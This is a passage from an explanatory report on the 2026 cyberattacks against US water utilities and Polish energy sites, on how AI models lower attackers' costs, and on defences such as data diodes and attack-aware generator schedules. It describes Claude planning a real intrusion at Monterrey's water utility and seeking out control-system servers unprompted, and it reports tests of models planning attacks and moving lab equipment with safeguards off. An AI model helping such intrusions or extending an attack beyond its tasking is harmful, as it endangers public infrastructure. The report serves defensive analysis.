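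The attackers went after industrial controllers that utilities had connected directly to the internet, commonly through a cellular modem. CISA said in an alert on 30 July that the attackers changed passwords, which locked operators out, and changed the controllers' network addresses, which disconnected the controllers. Attackers had done both to network equipment in Poland.

The Minnesota agency's count of 30 includes every system where investigators had confirmed malicious activity in its technology, whether or not anyone's water supply suffered. Four of the state's cities reported effects publicly. The clearest case is Braham, a city of about 1,700 people, where a worker found on the morning of Monday 27 July that the treatment plant's pump was not running. The city said the attackers shut down the controls, which stopped both the well and the plant, according to *Iran-style hackers shut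 down a Minnesota town's water plant* (Stengle and Tucker, 2026). *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (McLaughlin, 2026) says the crew took the plant offline while looking for the cause. Both accounts may be true if the pump failed first and the crew then stopped the rest.

Accounts of how long the disruption lasted also vary a little. McLaughlin writes that workers needed a couple of hours to restore the flow after taking manual control of the pump. Stengle and Tucker write that the city asked residents to save water for a few hours. The tower supplied the town in the meantime. McLaughlin's dates for the Minnesota attacks, 26 to 28 July, span one day more than the state's because they cover the days when towns announced their problems.

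Plymouth, a city of about 80,000, lost communication with its water equipment until Tuesday afternoon, but crews kept the system running, and neither the water level nor its quality suffered. Maple Plain declared a state of emergency and soon found that the immediate danger had passed. Braham and Plymouth could both rely on what engineers call manual fallback, in which staff run equipment by hand when its automatic control fails or when they have disconnected it.

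Michigan reported attacks on nine water systems on 1 August, and an official said all nine were operating "safely", according to Scripps News' *FBI investigates as Michigan joins Minnesota in reporting cyberattacks* (2026). Michigan's state police later said that every system had kept running and that local operators had dealt with the problems. McLaughlin lists Michigan among the states with outages, but this fits the official account only if the outages affected the controls and not the water supply.

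Reports differ on boil-water notices because some cover only Minnesota and others the whole country. Minnesota issued none, according to Kurrant's *Minnesota Water Utilities Hit By Coordinated Cyberattack Statewide*. CISA said in its alert that the national campaign led to such notices and to "sustained manual operations". One came from Clayton County, near Atlanta, where a pump station failed in the middle of the night. The notices were precautions. When pressure drops, untreated groundwater can get into the pipes, so a utility may tell people to boil their water before anyone has found contamination.

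Some other places had more severe physical effects than Braham. The FBI reported "loss of pressure and flooding", but drinking water in the affected regions remained safe, according to Axios' *Cyberattacks target water systems in at least 12 states* (2026).

### How large the campaign was

The known size of the campaign grew for a month. On 30 July the FBI knew of seven affected states. By 4 August the number was at least 12, according to anonymous sources in ABC News' *At least 12 states face cyberattacks on their water systems, sources say* (2026), although officials had named only a handful. In late August CISA gave a figure of more than 100 water systems for July. eSecurity Planet's *Hackers Target Over 100 U.S. Water Systems in a Single Month* (2026) explains that this figure counts targeted systems. Fewer may have been breached, and one utility may own several of the systems.

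The United States has more than 150,000 water and wastewater systems, so the attackers targeted fewer than one in a thousand. Specialists were struck by how many of the attacks had a physical effect at the same time. Rob Lee, who runs Dragos, told McLaughlin that he could not recall another case with this many targets. He also knew of victims in other industries that use the same controllers.

Attackers exploited the same flaw in many towns, but the failures in one town did not worsen those in another. Each town has its own wells and tower, so Braham's stopped pump did not lower the pressure in Plymouth. Of the four conditions for a system-wide attack, this campaign met one, the shared flaw, and largely lacked the other three. Thirty attacks on stations that feed a single regional main would have been much more serious.

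Future attackers may find it easier to learn how a utility's equipment works. In August a ransomware group called Barracuda claimed responsibility for stealing nearly 850,000 files from Micro-Comm, a supplier to the water sector, SC Media reports. The theft appears to be a separate crime, committed for money, but the files include system diagrams and particular customers' settings. It came to light days after five federal agencies warned that attackers were using AI to write attack code.

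### Who attacked the water systems?

The American government had not publicly blamed anyone by late August 2026, and it appears not to have done so since. Most specialists suspect Iran, which the United States had been fighting since the end of February. Several officials cited in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. spy agencies suspect Iran launched cyberattack on Minnesota water facilities* (2026) said American intelligence agencies had assessed that Iran was likely responsible.

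The public case for blaming Iran rests mainly on timing and precedent. In April, as EPA (2026) announced, four federal agencies warned that hackers affiliated with Iran were disrupting equipment at water systems. The agencies updated the warning four days before the Minnesota attacks. In 2023, a group linked to Iran defaced controllers at a water facility in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, with anti-Israel messages. Cynthia Kaiser, a former senior official in the FBI's cyber division, said investigators should treat the attacks as Iranian until somebody proves otherwise.

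That rule is sensible for deciding what to defend against, but it is weak as proof. The attackers used exposed controllers and, in some cases, factory passwords, which anybody could have used. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *CISA urges water utilities to take exposed systems down after Minnesota hacks* that a memo to the water industry mentioned Iran but presented no direct evidence about Minnesota. Minnesota's investigators saw similarities in timing and equipment but had not established that one culprit was behind every incident. Neither Iran nor its best-known hacking groups claimed the attacks.

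President Trump rejected the explanation that Iran was responsible and blamed Minnesota, calling the state "grossly incompetent". Schneier (2026), in *Iran Cyberattacks Against Minnesota Water Systems*, questioned this because six other states were known at the time to be affected. In Poland, by contrast, investigators published the addresses of the servers they had traced so that others could check their reasoning, and the governments took a position within seven months.

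### The sceptics' case

Some scholars expected results like these. The political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer argues in *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021) that cyber sabotage is usually slow, weak or hard to control. Saboteurs have to manipulate a system they did not build and stay hidden until they are ready. They can try to work quickly, cause severe effects or keep control of what happens, but improving one of these tends to weaken some of the others. He draws on Russian operations in Ukraine, where long preparation led to power cuts that lasted only hours. NotPetya, a destructive program that spread from Ukraine in 2017, caused enormous damage but escaped its makers' control and hit companies around the world, including some in Russia.

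In *Beyond Cyber-Doom*, the communication scholar Sean Lawson criticises scenarios in which a cyber-attack makes a society collapse. He contrasts them with past blackouts, natural disasters and wartime bombing, in which people mostly coped and helped one another.

The two campaigns allow a rough test of the trilemma.

| Attack | Known preparation | Strongest known effect | Where control slipped |
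|---|---|---|---|
| Polish wind and solar farms | At least three weeks | Grid companies lost contact with the farms | The program gave up on part of a network after one failure |
| Large Polish heat plant | Possibly nine months | Some lost data | Security software halted the program twice |
| Smaller Polish heat plant | 11 days | A turbine stopped for a short time | Staff began repairs with the intruders still inside |
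| American water systems | Unknown | Lost pressure and some flooding | Crews ran equipment by hand |

"Weak" fits all four rows, but "slow" does not. The attackers went from the first scan of the private network to a stopped turbine in eleven days, which is very quick by the standard of the Ukrainian operations, even if the earlier break-in at the wind farm took longer. Their haste may have made the attack less effective, as Maschmeyer would predict. They failed to connect to some of the plant's motor controls, most likely because they had not finished exploring, and they never got into its firewall.

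The Polish attack also did not combine breadth with depth. It hit at least 30 farms with a standard procedure that required little knowledge of any one farm, and it stopped no generation. Stopping a turbine required studying one plant for more than a week. The trilemma describes a single operation and does not account for the number of targets, although a shared flaw helps an attacker most when there are many. If learning to damage one substation takes three weeks and repeating the damage at another takes an hour, damaging thirty takes little more time than damaging one. But the attacker saves this time only on the parts that the sites have in common, which may not be the parts that matter.

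Braham provides a little evidence for Lawson's view. The town held its annual Pie Day a few days after the attack. But saving water for a few hours is not a severe test, and nobody knows how people in the Polish city would have behaved after a week without heat in a snowstorm.

Jake Braun, a former White House cyber official, thinks Iran wanted to show that it could cut off water to military bases and data centres, and to weaken Americans' trust in their government during an unpopular war. If he is right, headlines might have been enough, even without physical damage. But nobody claimed responsibility for the attacks, and the American president said they came from Minnesota, which made them less effective as a threat.

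The attackers may also have been able to do worse than they did. CISA warned in July that Iranian hackers had tampered with the program inside some controllers in a way that let equipment become unsafe without alerting anyone. The operators would "see normal displays", Kurt Gaudette of Dragos told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). This is false data injection aimed at a person, and switching to manual control does not help until somebody realises that the screen is wrong. Chris Hughes, a water operator in Vermont, told McLaughlin's colleagues that poisoning water remotely might be difficult, but he had come to think that a hacker could burst a pipe by making the pressure swing.

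Under the trilemma, an attacker who is willing to wait can still carry out severe sabotage. American officials believe that Volt Typhoon, a group linked to China, has been hiding in US infrastructure for years so that it can disrupt it during a conflict, such as an invasion of Taiwan. Such a group has had time to learn how each site works, which the attackers in Poland and Minnesota mostly did not have. But it also has to stay hidden that whole time, and a utility that replaces a controller or changes its passwords may undo the group's work without knowing about the intrusion.

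## What does AI add to an attacker's abilities?

The attackers in Poland and Minnesota mostly had too little time to learn how each site worked. An AI-enabled attacker, meaning a person or group that uses AI models to plan, write or carry out parts of an attack, can learn faster and needs less skill to start. Each target then takes less work, so many small targets that attackers used to ignore become worth attacking. In real attacks on industrial equipment, investigators have so far found AI mainly in the early stages, such as exploring a network and writing code. In laboratory tests, AI models have moved physical equipment.

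### Why small utilities become worth attacking

Suppose a region has 200 small water utilities that all use the same make of controller. Disrupting one is worth $10,000 to an attacker, in ransom or equivalent publicity, and one attempt in five succeeds, so an attempt is worth $2,000 on average. But the attacker first has to find out what equipment the utility has and what each pump does. If this takes a specialist two weeks and costs $8,000, none of the utilities is worth attacking. If AI cuts this cost to $500, all of them are.

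| | Study by a specialist | Study with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of studying one utility | $8,000 | $500 |
| Average value of one attempt | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Average result per utility | $6,000 loss | $1,500 gain |
| Result for all 200 | $1.2 million loss | $300,000 gain |
| Smallest prize that justifies an attempt | $40,000 | $2,500 |

These figures are invented, but the reasoning in the last row applies generally. If one attempt in five succeeds, the prize has to be worth at least five times the cost of an attempt. A big city's utility might be worth $40,000 to an attacker with or without AI, so AI makes less difference to it. Small utilities lose more, because they had been protected by not being worth an attacker's effort.

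Their shared equipment makes this worse, because the attacker can spread the cost of developing an attack across many utilities. If developing an attack on the common controller costs a one-time $100,000, the gain from 200 utilities falls to $200,000, while attacking only 50 would lose $25,000. The attacker needs at least 67 utilities to cover the development cost.

AI also lets attacks come closer together. A single specialist would need 400 weeks, or nearly eight years, to study all 200 utilities, and the region could deal with the attacks one at a time. If AI agents (models that carry out a series of steps by themselves) studied ten utilities a day, the work would take 20 days. The attacker could then strike every utility on the same morning, and the region would not have enough specialists and spare parts to repair them all at once.

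In this example, AI makes an attempt cheaper but no more likely to succeed, so the attacker's advantage is easily lost. If the utilities changed their factory passwords and the success rate fell to one in 25, the attacker would spend $500 on an attempt worth $400 on average. Governments that sponsor hackers do not count profits this way, but they have a limited number of experts, so they face a similar tradeoff between the weeks an attempt takes and its chance of success.

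*Porting a PLC Exploit With AI Takes Hours and Hundreds of Dollars* (Kovacs, 2026) reports an actual price for one part of an attacker's work, adapting an attack on one industrial controller so that it works on another. Researchers at Forescout did this with Claude, a model made by the American company Anthropic, but the process ruined the controller. That would be a failure for an intruder who wanted to operate a pump, though it might be enough for one who only wanted to stop it.

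Attackers still have plenty of targets. Geller (2026) reports in *Internet exposure of AI tools, ICS devices continues to grow* that the amount of industrial equipment strangers could reach over the internet was still growing months after the attacks on American water systems. Public warnings and hacking campaigns had made little difference.

### The 2018 attack planner

Researchers were automating attack planning well before today's language models. In 2018 Gregory Falco and colleagues described an AI attack planner for smart cities, meant to help officials who had no good way of knowing which of their systems were most at risk. They found that a planning program could produce detailed, consistent descriptions of an attacker's possible routes, and that people without specialist training could use the results.

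That kind of planner can only combine the facts and rules people give it. A language model has already been trained on a great deal of technical writing, and it can write and run programs as well as list the steps of an attack. Falco and colleagues wanted to give city officials expert planning without an expert, and this is now available to attackers too.

### AI in real attacks

In August 2026 five American agencies warned of attackers who looked for poorly protected industrial controllers and used AI to write programs disguised as ordinary monitoring software. The programs could read and change a controller's memory, according to *Defending Against an Active Threat* (2026), by the National Security Agency (NSA), CISA, the FBI, the Department of Energy (DOE) and the EPA. The most frequent targets were in manufacturing, energy, water, chemicals, food and commercial buildings.

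The agencies judged that the activity was probably reconnaissance and preparation for later disruption. They reported no damage, named no culprit and did not explain how they knew that AI had written the code. They were firm, however, that AI was "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time" that such programs require.

Reconnaissance is so common that, on its own, it is a poor guide to what will follow. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) reports that the security company Cato Networks counted more than 235,000 automated requests to read data from industrial equipment at 14,426 internet addresses in the autumn of 2025. All the attempts to change data came from one machine. The agencies were worried in August by the combination of reading data with code that could also change it.

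Brian Proctor, who runs the security company Frenos, told Greig that "the barrier that used to be expertise is now time" (*NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools*, 2026). He called the activity the first half of an operation and said the second half would take few resources. Frenos sells security testing to industrial companies, so Proctor has a commercial interest in the warning, but his point about the resources needed matches the example of the 200 utilities.

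In the best-documented case, an unknown attacker used commercial AI models to break into several Mexican government organisations between December 2025 and February 2026. One victim was the water and drainage utility that serves Monterrey. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* is based on more than 350 recovered files, most of them AI-written programs. Claude planned the intrusion and wrote the attacker's software, while OpenAI's GPT models sorted the stolen information into reports in Spanish.

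The attacker seems to have been after data and to have known little about industrial equipment. While exploring the utility's office network, Claude found a server that connected that network to the control systems. Nobody had told Claude to look for such a link, but it identified the server's purpose and rated it as a valuable target. Claude then read the supplier's documentation and tried a long list of passwords. None worked, and Dragos found no sign that the attacker reached the control systems.

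The intrusion at Monterrey was stopped by a password that the attacker couldn't guess. The case is still worrying because, within hours of the attacker gaining access, the model had led them to industrial equipment they might never have noticed. A person would normally have needed much longer to find it. Dragos sells industrial security and could profit from alarm, but its assessment is restrained. It saw attackers using familiar techniques faster, but no new ability to attack industrial equipment. It also found no sign in any of its investigations of AI disrupting infrastructure by itself.

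Most of the other evidence is about whether AI wrote the attackers' code. CERT Polska suspected that one program from the Polish attacks contained AI-written code. Help Net Security, citing a review by the security company Kaspersky, lists three more groups whose recent software appeared to be partly AI-written. Such judgements depend largely on the code's style and can be wrong.

### Tests of attack planning

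Tests can show a model's abilities before any attacker has used them. *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports the largest recent set of tests, which Frenos published in October 2026. The company ran nearly 17,000 tests on ten AI models, including 2,520 attempts to build a complete attack plan. Each model received information about possible targets and had to put together the steps towards a given objective.

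Three of the ten models succeeded in about 90 per cent of attempts, while three others that Frenos also considered to be at the frontier succeeded in 17.9 to 31.9 per cent. Sabin gives no reason for the gap. The lower-scoring models may be less capable, or they may have refused to plan attacks. The reason matters because an attacker may find a way round a refusal or switch to another model.

The best open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, succeeded in 36.2 per cent of attempts, and the best American one in 5.2 per cent. These models matter more than their scores suggest, because no company can monitor how people use a downloaded copy or take it away from a criminal. An attacker can also let such a model try repeatedly at little cost, but must then tell which of its plans would work, and a novice may not be able to.

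Frenos did not carry out the plans, so a success in these tests means only that a plan satisfied the testers. It also did not name the models, which makes the results hard for others to check. The numbers could be too low. Harry Thomas, a Frenos co-founder, told Sabin that the researchers had guided the models with fairly simple software and that a better set-up might have improved the results.

### Tests on simulated networks

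The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI models by having them attack simulated networks called cyber ranges. A model must carry out a series of steps to succeed, so a plausible plan is not enough. One range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on industrial controls. No model had completed it until May 2026, when a newer version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did so in three of ten attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. The same version completed a simulated attack on a company's office network in six of ten attempts.

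Three successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. Even a rate of 30 per cent would be useful to an attacker who can keep trying, since five independent attempts would give an 83 per cent chance of at least one success. At a real utility, the attempts would not be independent, because a failed one might alert the staff.

Cooling Tower was easier than a real plant because the model started with access to the network and nobody was defending it. AISI says its results do not show how such abilities would work against defended systems in the real world.

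The institute has since made its tests harder. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that the two OpenAI models solved the institute's most difficult range, Zero Energy, in every completed run. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time. Zero Energy has stronger security than the earlier ranges, and its designers did not plant a route for the models to find. AISI ran the models with their safeguards against hacking switched off, so an ordinary customer would not get the same results.

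*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) explains that Zero Energy represents a well-protected office network, so results from it do not show that the models can operate a plant. The results still matter to utilities because a model that can break into a better-protected office network would let more attackers get as far as the Monterrey intruder, who was already in the office network and looking for a way into the plant's control systems.

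AISI also measures how long the hacking tasks that models can complete would take a human expert. In February 2026 it estimated that the length of task models could complete 80 per cent of the time had been doubling every 4.7 months, a nearly sixfold increase in a year. Two models released soon afterwards did better than the trend predicted. AISI warns that the estimates rely on only six tasks of eight hours or more, and the tasks are not specifically industrial. At anything like this pace, though, a result from May would be a poor guide to what models could do in December.

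The consultancy Booz Allen tested AI models on physical equipment in an isolated laboratory. Townsend (2026) reports in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* that the models met every objective in eight scenarios. The tests assumed that an attacker had already taken over a device at the edge of the network. From there, the models reached the industrial control network in just over 16 minutes. They also navigated unfamiliar systems and changed their approach when blocked.

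The intruders at the smaller Polish heat plant took 11 days from their first scan to a stopped turbine. That isn't directly comparable with the laboratory's 16 minutes, which cover only reaching the control network. The laboratory test also put no customers' heating at risk. Another reason for caution is that Booz Allen sells cybersecurity services. But the laboratory result provides evidence that the Frenos and Monterrey cases don't, because Frenos never carried out its plans and the intruder at Monterrey never reached the equipment.

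RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes a model that saved time and money by using the progress another model had already made against the same system. A utility that doesn't fully clean up after a break-in may therefore be quicker and cheaper to attack again. RAND also argues that future tests should include active defenders, because models have nearly mastered exercises without them.

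### Three scenarios

An attacker might target many utilities at once to frighten the public or put pressure on a government. Each utility has to be studied separately, which AI would do, and dozens of towns might lose automatic control on the same morning. The attack would most likely fail at the last step, from reaching a controller to causing lasting harm. Crews may be able to keep the water flowing by hand, as in Minnesota, and utilities that the attacker has not yet reached can disconnect once the first reports come in. Even a clumsy attempt may do unintended damage, because industrial equipment can react badly to unexpected messages, as Sabin points out.

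**Coordinated appliances.** An attacker could try to unbalance a power grid by switching many hijacked appliances at once. In simulations by Shekari and colleagues, an attacker who knew where and when the grid was weak needed far fewer devices. AI could help find those places and times, as well as flaws in suppliers' platforms. On a large grid, the most likely effect would be that automatic load shedding cuts off some customers for a while. But the attack would probably fail because too few hijacked devices would be in the right region. AI can work out where an extra gigawatt of demand would do the most harm, but it can't change where the appliances are. It would also have incomplete information about the grid, and the first full trial would reveal the attack to the operator.

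**AI might let an attacker keep false readings believable as conditions change and staff respond.** The attacker wants operators to see normal screens, so that they leave a dangerous situation alone or make it worse. Proctor described the possible result to Greig as "a physical process running in a state nobody in the control room can see". Part of this has already happened without any known help from AI. The FBI found that hackers with suspected links to Iran had altered the data on operators' displays, according to Help Net Security. The deception fails when somebody checks a measurement that the attacker does not control, for example by looking into the tank. It may also fail earlier, because convincing false readings have to match how that particular plant behaves, which takes more than a general knowledge of pumps.

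### Do the old limits still hold?

Many specialists think AI speeds up old methods without removing the physical limits on what an attack can do. Experts interviewed for *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* (Sabin, 2026) said AI was making existing weaknesses easier to exploit, but not fundamentally changing how hackers get in. Attackers once had to buy a controller or read its manuals before attacking it, and a model can now shorten that work. The summer's attacks still caused only limited disruption. In Britain, a reported break-in shut down a power plant for four days but did not affect the country's wider supply.

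On this view, the equipment limits what an attacker can do, however clever the attacker is. A full water tower still holds two days' supply, and the wired-in unit at a traffic signal blocks conflicting green lights whether a person or an AI model sends the command.

The reply is that attackers' ignorance has protected utilities at least as much as physical constraints have. Help Net Security contrasts two recent attempts on Israeli targets. At a food producer, an intruder who understood refrigeration took control of valves in the refrigeration system and flooded the compressors with liquid carbon dioxide, which destroyed them. Engineers spent most of a week rebuilding the system. The other attempt used a program meant to sabotage water plants, but a programming error made it delete itself, and its makers had never finished the part that would have changed the chlorine level. Kaspersky's researchers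 describe many recent attempts on industrial systems as "timid, lazy, or clumsy".

If attackers have failed mainly because they did not understand the machinery, AI could remove that obstacle. Katell Thielemann, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, warns in TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes* that models can take in technical drawings and process manuals from public sources. Anyone determined enough could then learn how a control loop works. In the Monterrey case, somebody who apparently did not know why an industrial server was important had already learned it from the model.

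Both sides are describing real limits, and AI affects them differently. AI can probably already teach an attacker how refrigeration works in general. It is less certain that it can learn how one old, badly documented plant behaves, because that takes access, time and some trial and error. In the Forescout experiment, for example, trial and error ruined a controller. Stolen documents would help, such as the files taken from a supplier to American water utilities in August.

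Physical limits in the equipment work regardless of what the attacker knows, but they protect only the places that have them. A town without a water tower lacks this protection, as does a pump whose safety switch exists only in software. Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, compares the contest between digital attackers and defenders to a treadmill that AI has made faster, and doubts that defenders can stay ahead by digital skill alone. If the laboratory is right, a small utility with little money may gain more from one safety device that no remote command can override than from trying to keep up with attackers' software.

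## Which defences limit damage across a whole network?

A safety device that no remote command can override protects one pump, whoever attacks it. Protecting a city also requires preventing thousands of devices from failing together and one failure from causing another. The measures that have worked in real attacks, such as changing factory passwords and having crews who can run a plant by hand, are old and fairly cheap. Defences against hijacked appliances exist mainly in simulations. AI helps defenders find flaws, but often much faster than owners can repair them.

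### Fewer shared flaws

If a manufacturer gives each of 1,000 controllers its own random password, an attacker who learns one password can get into only one of them. Mirai, which began with a list of 62 factory logins, would hardly have spread among such devices. Attackers can still steal a random password, so in their August advisory the NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA also tell owners to require a second proof of identity from anyone who connects to a plant remotely.

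Signing protects the updates that a manufacturer sends to all its devices. The manufacturer signs each update with a private key, and the device checks the signature with a matching public key. The public key cannot produce new signatures, so someone who takes a device apart finds nothing that helps to forge an update. The Philips lamps lacked this protection. A device will still accept a harmful update if the manufacturer has made a mistake or an intruder controls its signing system. Sending each update to a few machines first, as CrowdStrike now does, limits the damage in those cases.

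Using different suppliers matters most where one machine is supposed to back up another. Products from two brands may still share a piece of software, so a buyer who wants real variety has to ask what each product contains.

Taking a controller off the public internet means far fewer people can exploit its flaws, though the flaws remain. Doing so would have blocked the main route in the July attacks on American water systems. The five agencies advise owners to start by listing every controller they have, because a contractor may have connected one without telling them. Owners who disconnect their controllers also protect those who don't, because an infection dies out when too few devices are vulnerable.

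### Barriers inside the network

Security staff segment a network by sorting its machines into zones according to importance and exposure, then putting firewalls between the zones to let only permitted messages through. An intruder who takes over one of 100 machines on an undivided network can try to attack the other 99. If the network is divided into ten zones of ten machines, the intruder can reach only nine others without getting past a firewall.

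Those barriers can also fail together if they all depend on one gateway. Many of the Polish wind and solar farms had divided their networks into segments, but the attackers had administrator rights on the gateway that controlled traffic between the segments. CERT Polska thinks the attackers probably used those rights to obtain an account that could reach every segment.

The Australian Signals Directorate's guide *CI Fortify* (2026), written with foreign partners, recommends physical separation for the most important systems. Physically separate networks share no switches, routers or computers. The cybersecurity agency considers divisions that exist only in software settings "minimally effective" and accepts them only as a temporary measure.

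A one-way link, or data diode, lets readings leave a plant but lets nothing in. In a typical design, the plant's end of an optical fibre has only a light source and the other end has only a light detector, so changing the software cannot reverse the flow. With a diode at the small town's water tower, the operator could still read the water level, but an intruder in the office could not change a set point. The operator could not change it through the diode either, and would need a separate guarded connection for commands or have to drive to the tower. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that a badly installed diode can disrupt a plant, because some software waits for replies that the diode blocks.

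A private cellular network keeps out the public, but it doesn't necessarily stop the devices on it from contacting one another. Attackers exploited this to get from a Polish wind farm to a heat plant. If any of 500 devices on such a network can contact any other, there are 500 × 499 ÷ 2 = 124,750 possible connections. Wind farms and power plants generally need to contact only the grid company's control centre, so blocking contact between devices would leave 500 connections.

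CERT Polska recommends this setting, but only the organisation that runs the network can apply it. If a plant can't check or change the settings, CERT Polska advises it to trust the private network no more than the internet. The Australian agency gives the same advice about any network provided by a telecom company. It tells operators to encrypt messages with a separate device and not to rely on encryption built into plant equipment. Encryption keeps others on the network from reading or altering the messages but can't keep the connection working during an outage.

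### Delays built into appliances

A limit built into home appliances could make a load-altering attack less sudden. Firewalls around power companies don't protect those appliances.

If an attacker switches on a million one-kilowatt water heaters at once, demand jumps by a gigawatt. If each heater first waits for a random time of up to ten minutes, demand rises by about 1.7 megawatts per second, which gives power stations time to increase their output. The delay has to be random, because a million heaters that each wait exactly ten minutes would still switch on together.

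The total still reaches a gigawatt after ten minutes, so the grid needs enough spare generation to supply it. Few people would notice the delay on a water heater or a car charger, but it would make a kettle useless and batteries too slow to help when the frequency falls.

### Generator schedules that allow for an attack

Even a grid with enough generation can black out if an attack overloads its lines. Soltan, Mittal and Poor (2018), in *Protecting the Grid against IoT Botnets of High-Wattage Devices*, proposed setting the generators so that after an attack, every line would stay within its limit until the operator had time to act.

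Suppose a town uses 125 megawatts. A distant power plant charges $30 per megawatt-hour, but its line to the town can carry only 100 megawatts. A plant in the town charges $60. The cheapest schedule takes 100 megawatts from the distant plant and 25 from the local one. If hijacked appliances then raise demand by 8 per cent, or 10 megawatts, both plants automatically increase their output, in this example by 5 megawatts each.

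| Schedule | Distant plant | Local plant | Cost per hour | Load on the line after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest | 100 MW | 25 MW | $4,500 | 105 MW, above its limit |
| Safer | 95 MW | 30 MW | $4,650 | 100 MW, at its limit |

The safer schedule costs about 3 per cent more. Finding such a schedule for a real grid is much harder, partly because once a generator reaches its maximum output, the others must supply its share of any extra power. If the local plant could produce only 30 megawatts, the distant plant would have to supply all ten extra megawatts, and even the safer schedule would overload the line.

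Soltan and his co-authors developed two methods for finding such schedules. SAFE (Securing Additional margin For generators in Economic dispatch) keeps spare capacity at the generators and needs only one calculation. IMMUNE (Iteratively MiniMize and boUNd Economic dispatch) repeats its calculation a few times and finds a cheaper schedule. On a 39-node model of the New England grid, SAFE raised the cost of generation by at most 6 per cent and IMMUNE by at most 2 per cent. With either method, no line would overload if an attacker changed demand by up to 8 per cent at each location.

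Using the safer schedule every hour would add 2 per cent to generation costs, or $100 million a year for a grid that spends $5 billion. That is a lot to spend on guarding against an attack that nobody is known to have carried out. An operator could instead use the schedule only in tense periods, or let lines overload for a few minutes and then adjust the generators. Soltan and colleagues devised ways to check beforehand that such an adjustment would work. On the New England model, it works for changes in demand of up to 9.62 per cent. Neither approach protects the grid's frequency, which still depends on inertia, reserves and, as a last resort, automatic load shedding.

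Safer schedules are designed for a botnet of a given size. *Integrated Cyber-Physical Resiliency for Power Grids under IoT-Enabled Dynamic Botnet Attacks* (Zhao, Chen and Zhu, 2024) models a defender who can also shrink the botnet. The model links two contests. In the first, malware spreads between appliances like a disease while the defender patches devices and changes passwords. The outcome determines how much electrical load the attacker controls. In the second, the attacker switches that load while the generators' controllers work to keep the grid stable. The researchers looked for a Nash equilibrium in each contest, which is a pair of strategies where neither side can gain by changing only its own. They report that the combined defence worked in simulations of a 39-node grid.

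Joining the two contests makes it possible to compare defences that different organisations usually pay for. If a grid can absorb a sudden change of 1 gigawatt and an attacker controls 2 gigawatts, defenders could patch half of the hijacked devices, add a gigawatt of fast batteries, or do some of each. Zhao and colleagues assume one defender can do both, but in practice a grid operator can buy batteries and usually can't patch a customer's water heater.

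### Storage, backup power and islands

Storage stops a cascade only if it lasts longer than the failure it covers. A four-hour battery at a phone mast lets people call ambulances early in a 12-hour blackout, but it runs out before engineers need phones to restart the grid. A city that can afford only a few extra batteries might put them first at the masts its repair crews use, since the loss of phones slowed recovery from the Iberian blackout.

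After a system-wide attack, many operators would order fuel for their generators at once. The Australian Signals Directorate expects them to compete for chemicals, suppliers' engineers and security specialists as well. It advises them to check whether their contracts give them priority, although a supplier can't put every customer first. It also says that nobody should be able to control backup power from a less important network, since an intruder there could switch it off.

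A power grid can also limit a cascade by separating into islands, which are parts that disconnect and supply themselves. In April 2025, disconnecting the lines to France protected the rest of Europe, but Spain and Portugal still lost power. An island survives only if its own generators and batteries can match its demand, so planners have to choose boundaries that make this possible. A hospital or district with its own supply may be able to reduce its demand enough by switching off less important equipment.

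Small islands are easier to unbalance than large grids. By the textbook relation, adding 2 megawatts of demand to a 100-megawatt island changes the frequency as fast as adding 1 gigawatt to a 50-gigawatt grid with the same inertia constant. An attacker would need 2,000 one-kilowatt air conditioners instead of a million, but all 2,000 would have to be on the island.

### Running while cut off

In October 2025, the Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* said infrastructure operators should be able to cut their vital systems off from all other networks for three months while maintaining critical services, and to rebuild those systems quickly. Similar guidance from the US agency CISA in May 2026 calls for safe operation in isolation "for weeks to months", according to Cybersecurity Dive. CISA tells operators to assume that, in a conflict, phone, internet and supplier connections will be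 unreliable and attackers will already have some access to the plant's network.

A plant that cuts itself off can often keep running under its own controllers, like the small town's water tower. Larger plants may stop because of an unnoticed dependence, such as a control system that checks passwords or sets its clock through the office network. The 2026 Australian guide tells operators to remove such dependences and to practise isolating all their vital systems together, because testing one system alone may miss some dependences.

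The guide also recommends isolating a plant in stages. In its example, an electricity company first blocks remote workers, later cuts every link between its office and control systems, and finally disconnects from other companies. Managers decide beforehand what would trigger each stage and keep a paper copy of the plan. Isolation has risks because security patches stop arriving, outside specialists can see less, and staff have to carry data in on portable drives that may be infected.

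If the controllers fail, people have to take over. In a survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, only 15 per cent of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operation beyond 48 hours. An industry coalition cited the finding in November (The IT Nerd, 2026, *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*). An earlier SANS survey, in 2023, found that 56 per cent had a written and practised plan for reduced or manual operation during a cyber incident. The two results are compatible, because a plan may cover only a day or two, and some organisations that can't keep up full service could still provide part of it.

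Staffing alone makes 48 hours a hard limit for many small utilities. Three employees who work 40 hours each cover only 120 of the 168 hours in a week. To keep just one person on duty around the clock, each would have to work 56 hours, and a utility with several pumping stations may need someone at each. Braham needed manual control for only a few hours, so its success is weak evidence that a town could manage for months.

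Many operators can't meet such goals without help. CISA has begun trial assessments of how well individual operators could run in isolation, but the regional offices that support this work have lost many staff. CISA has permission to hire 329 people across the whole agency. James Winebrenner, who runs the network security company Elisity, told longform.social that the programme "gets the doctrine right" but lacks the investment by operators that would make it practical. His company could profit from that investment, but CISA's staffing figures support his view.

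Operators also differ in how selectively they can ration a reduced service. Nick Andersen, CISA's acting director, told reporters that an energy company can choose to supply one customer before another, but water systems aren't designed for that. To keep a hospital supplied, a water utility may have to keep pressure up for the whole neighbourhood.

### AI that watches plant networks

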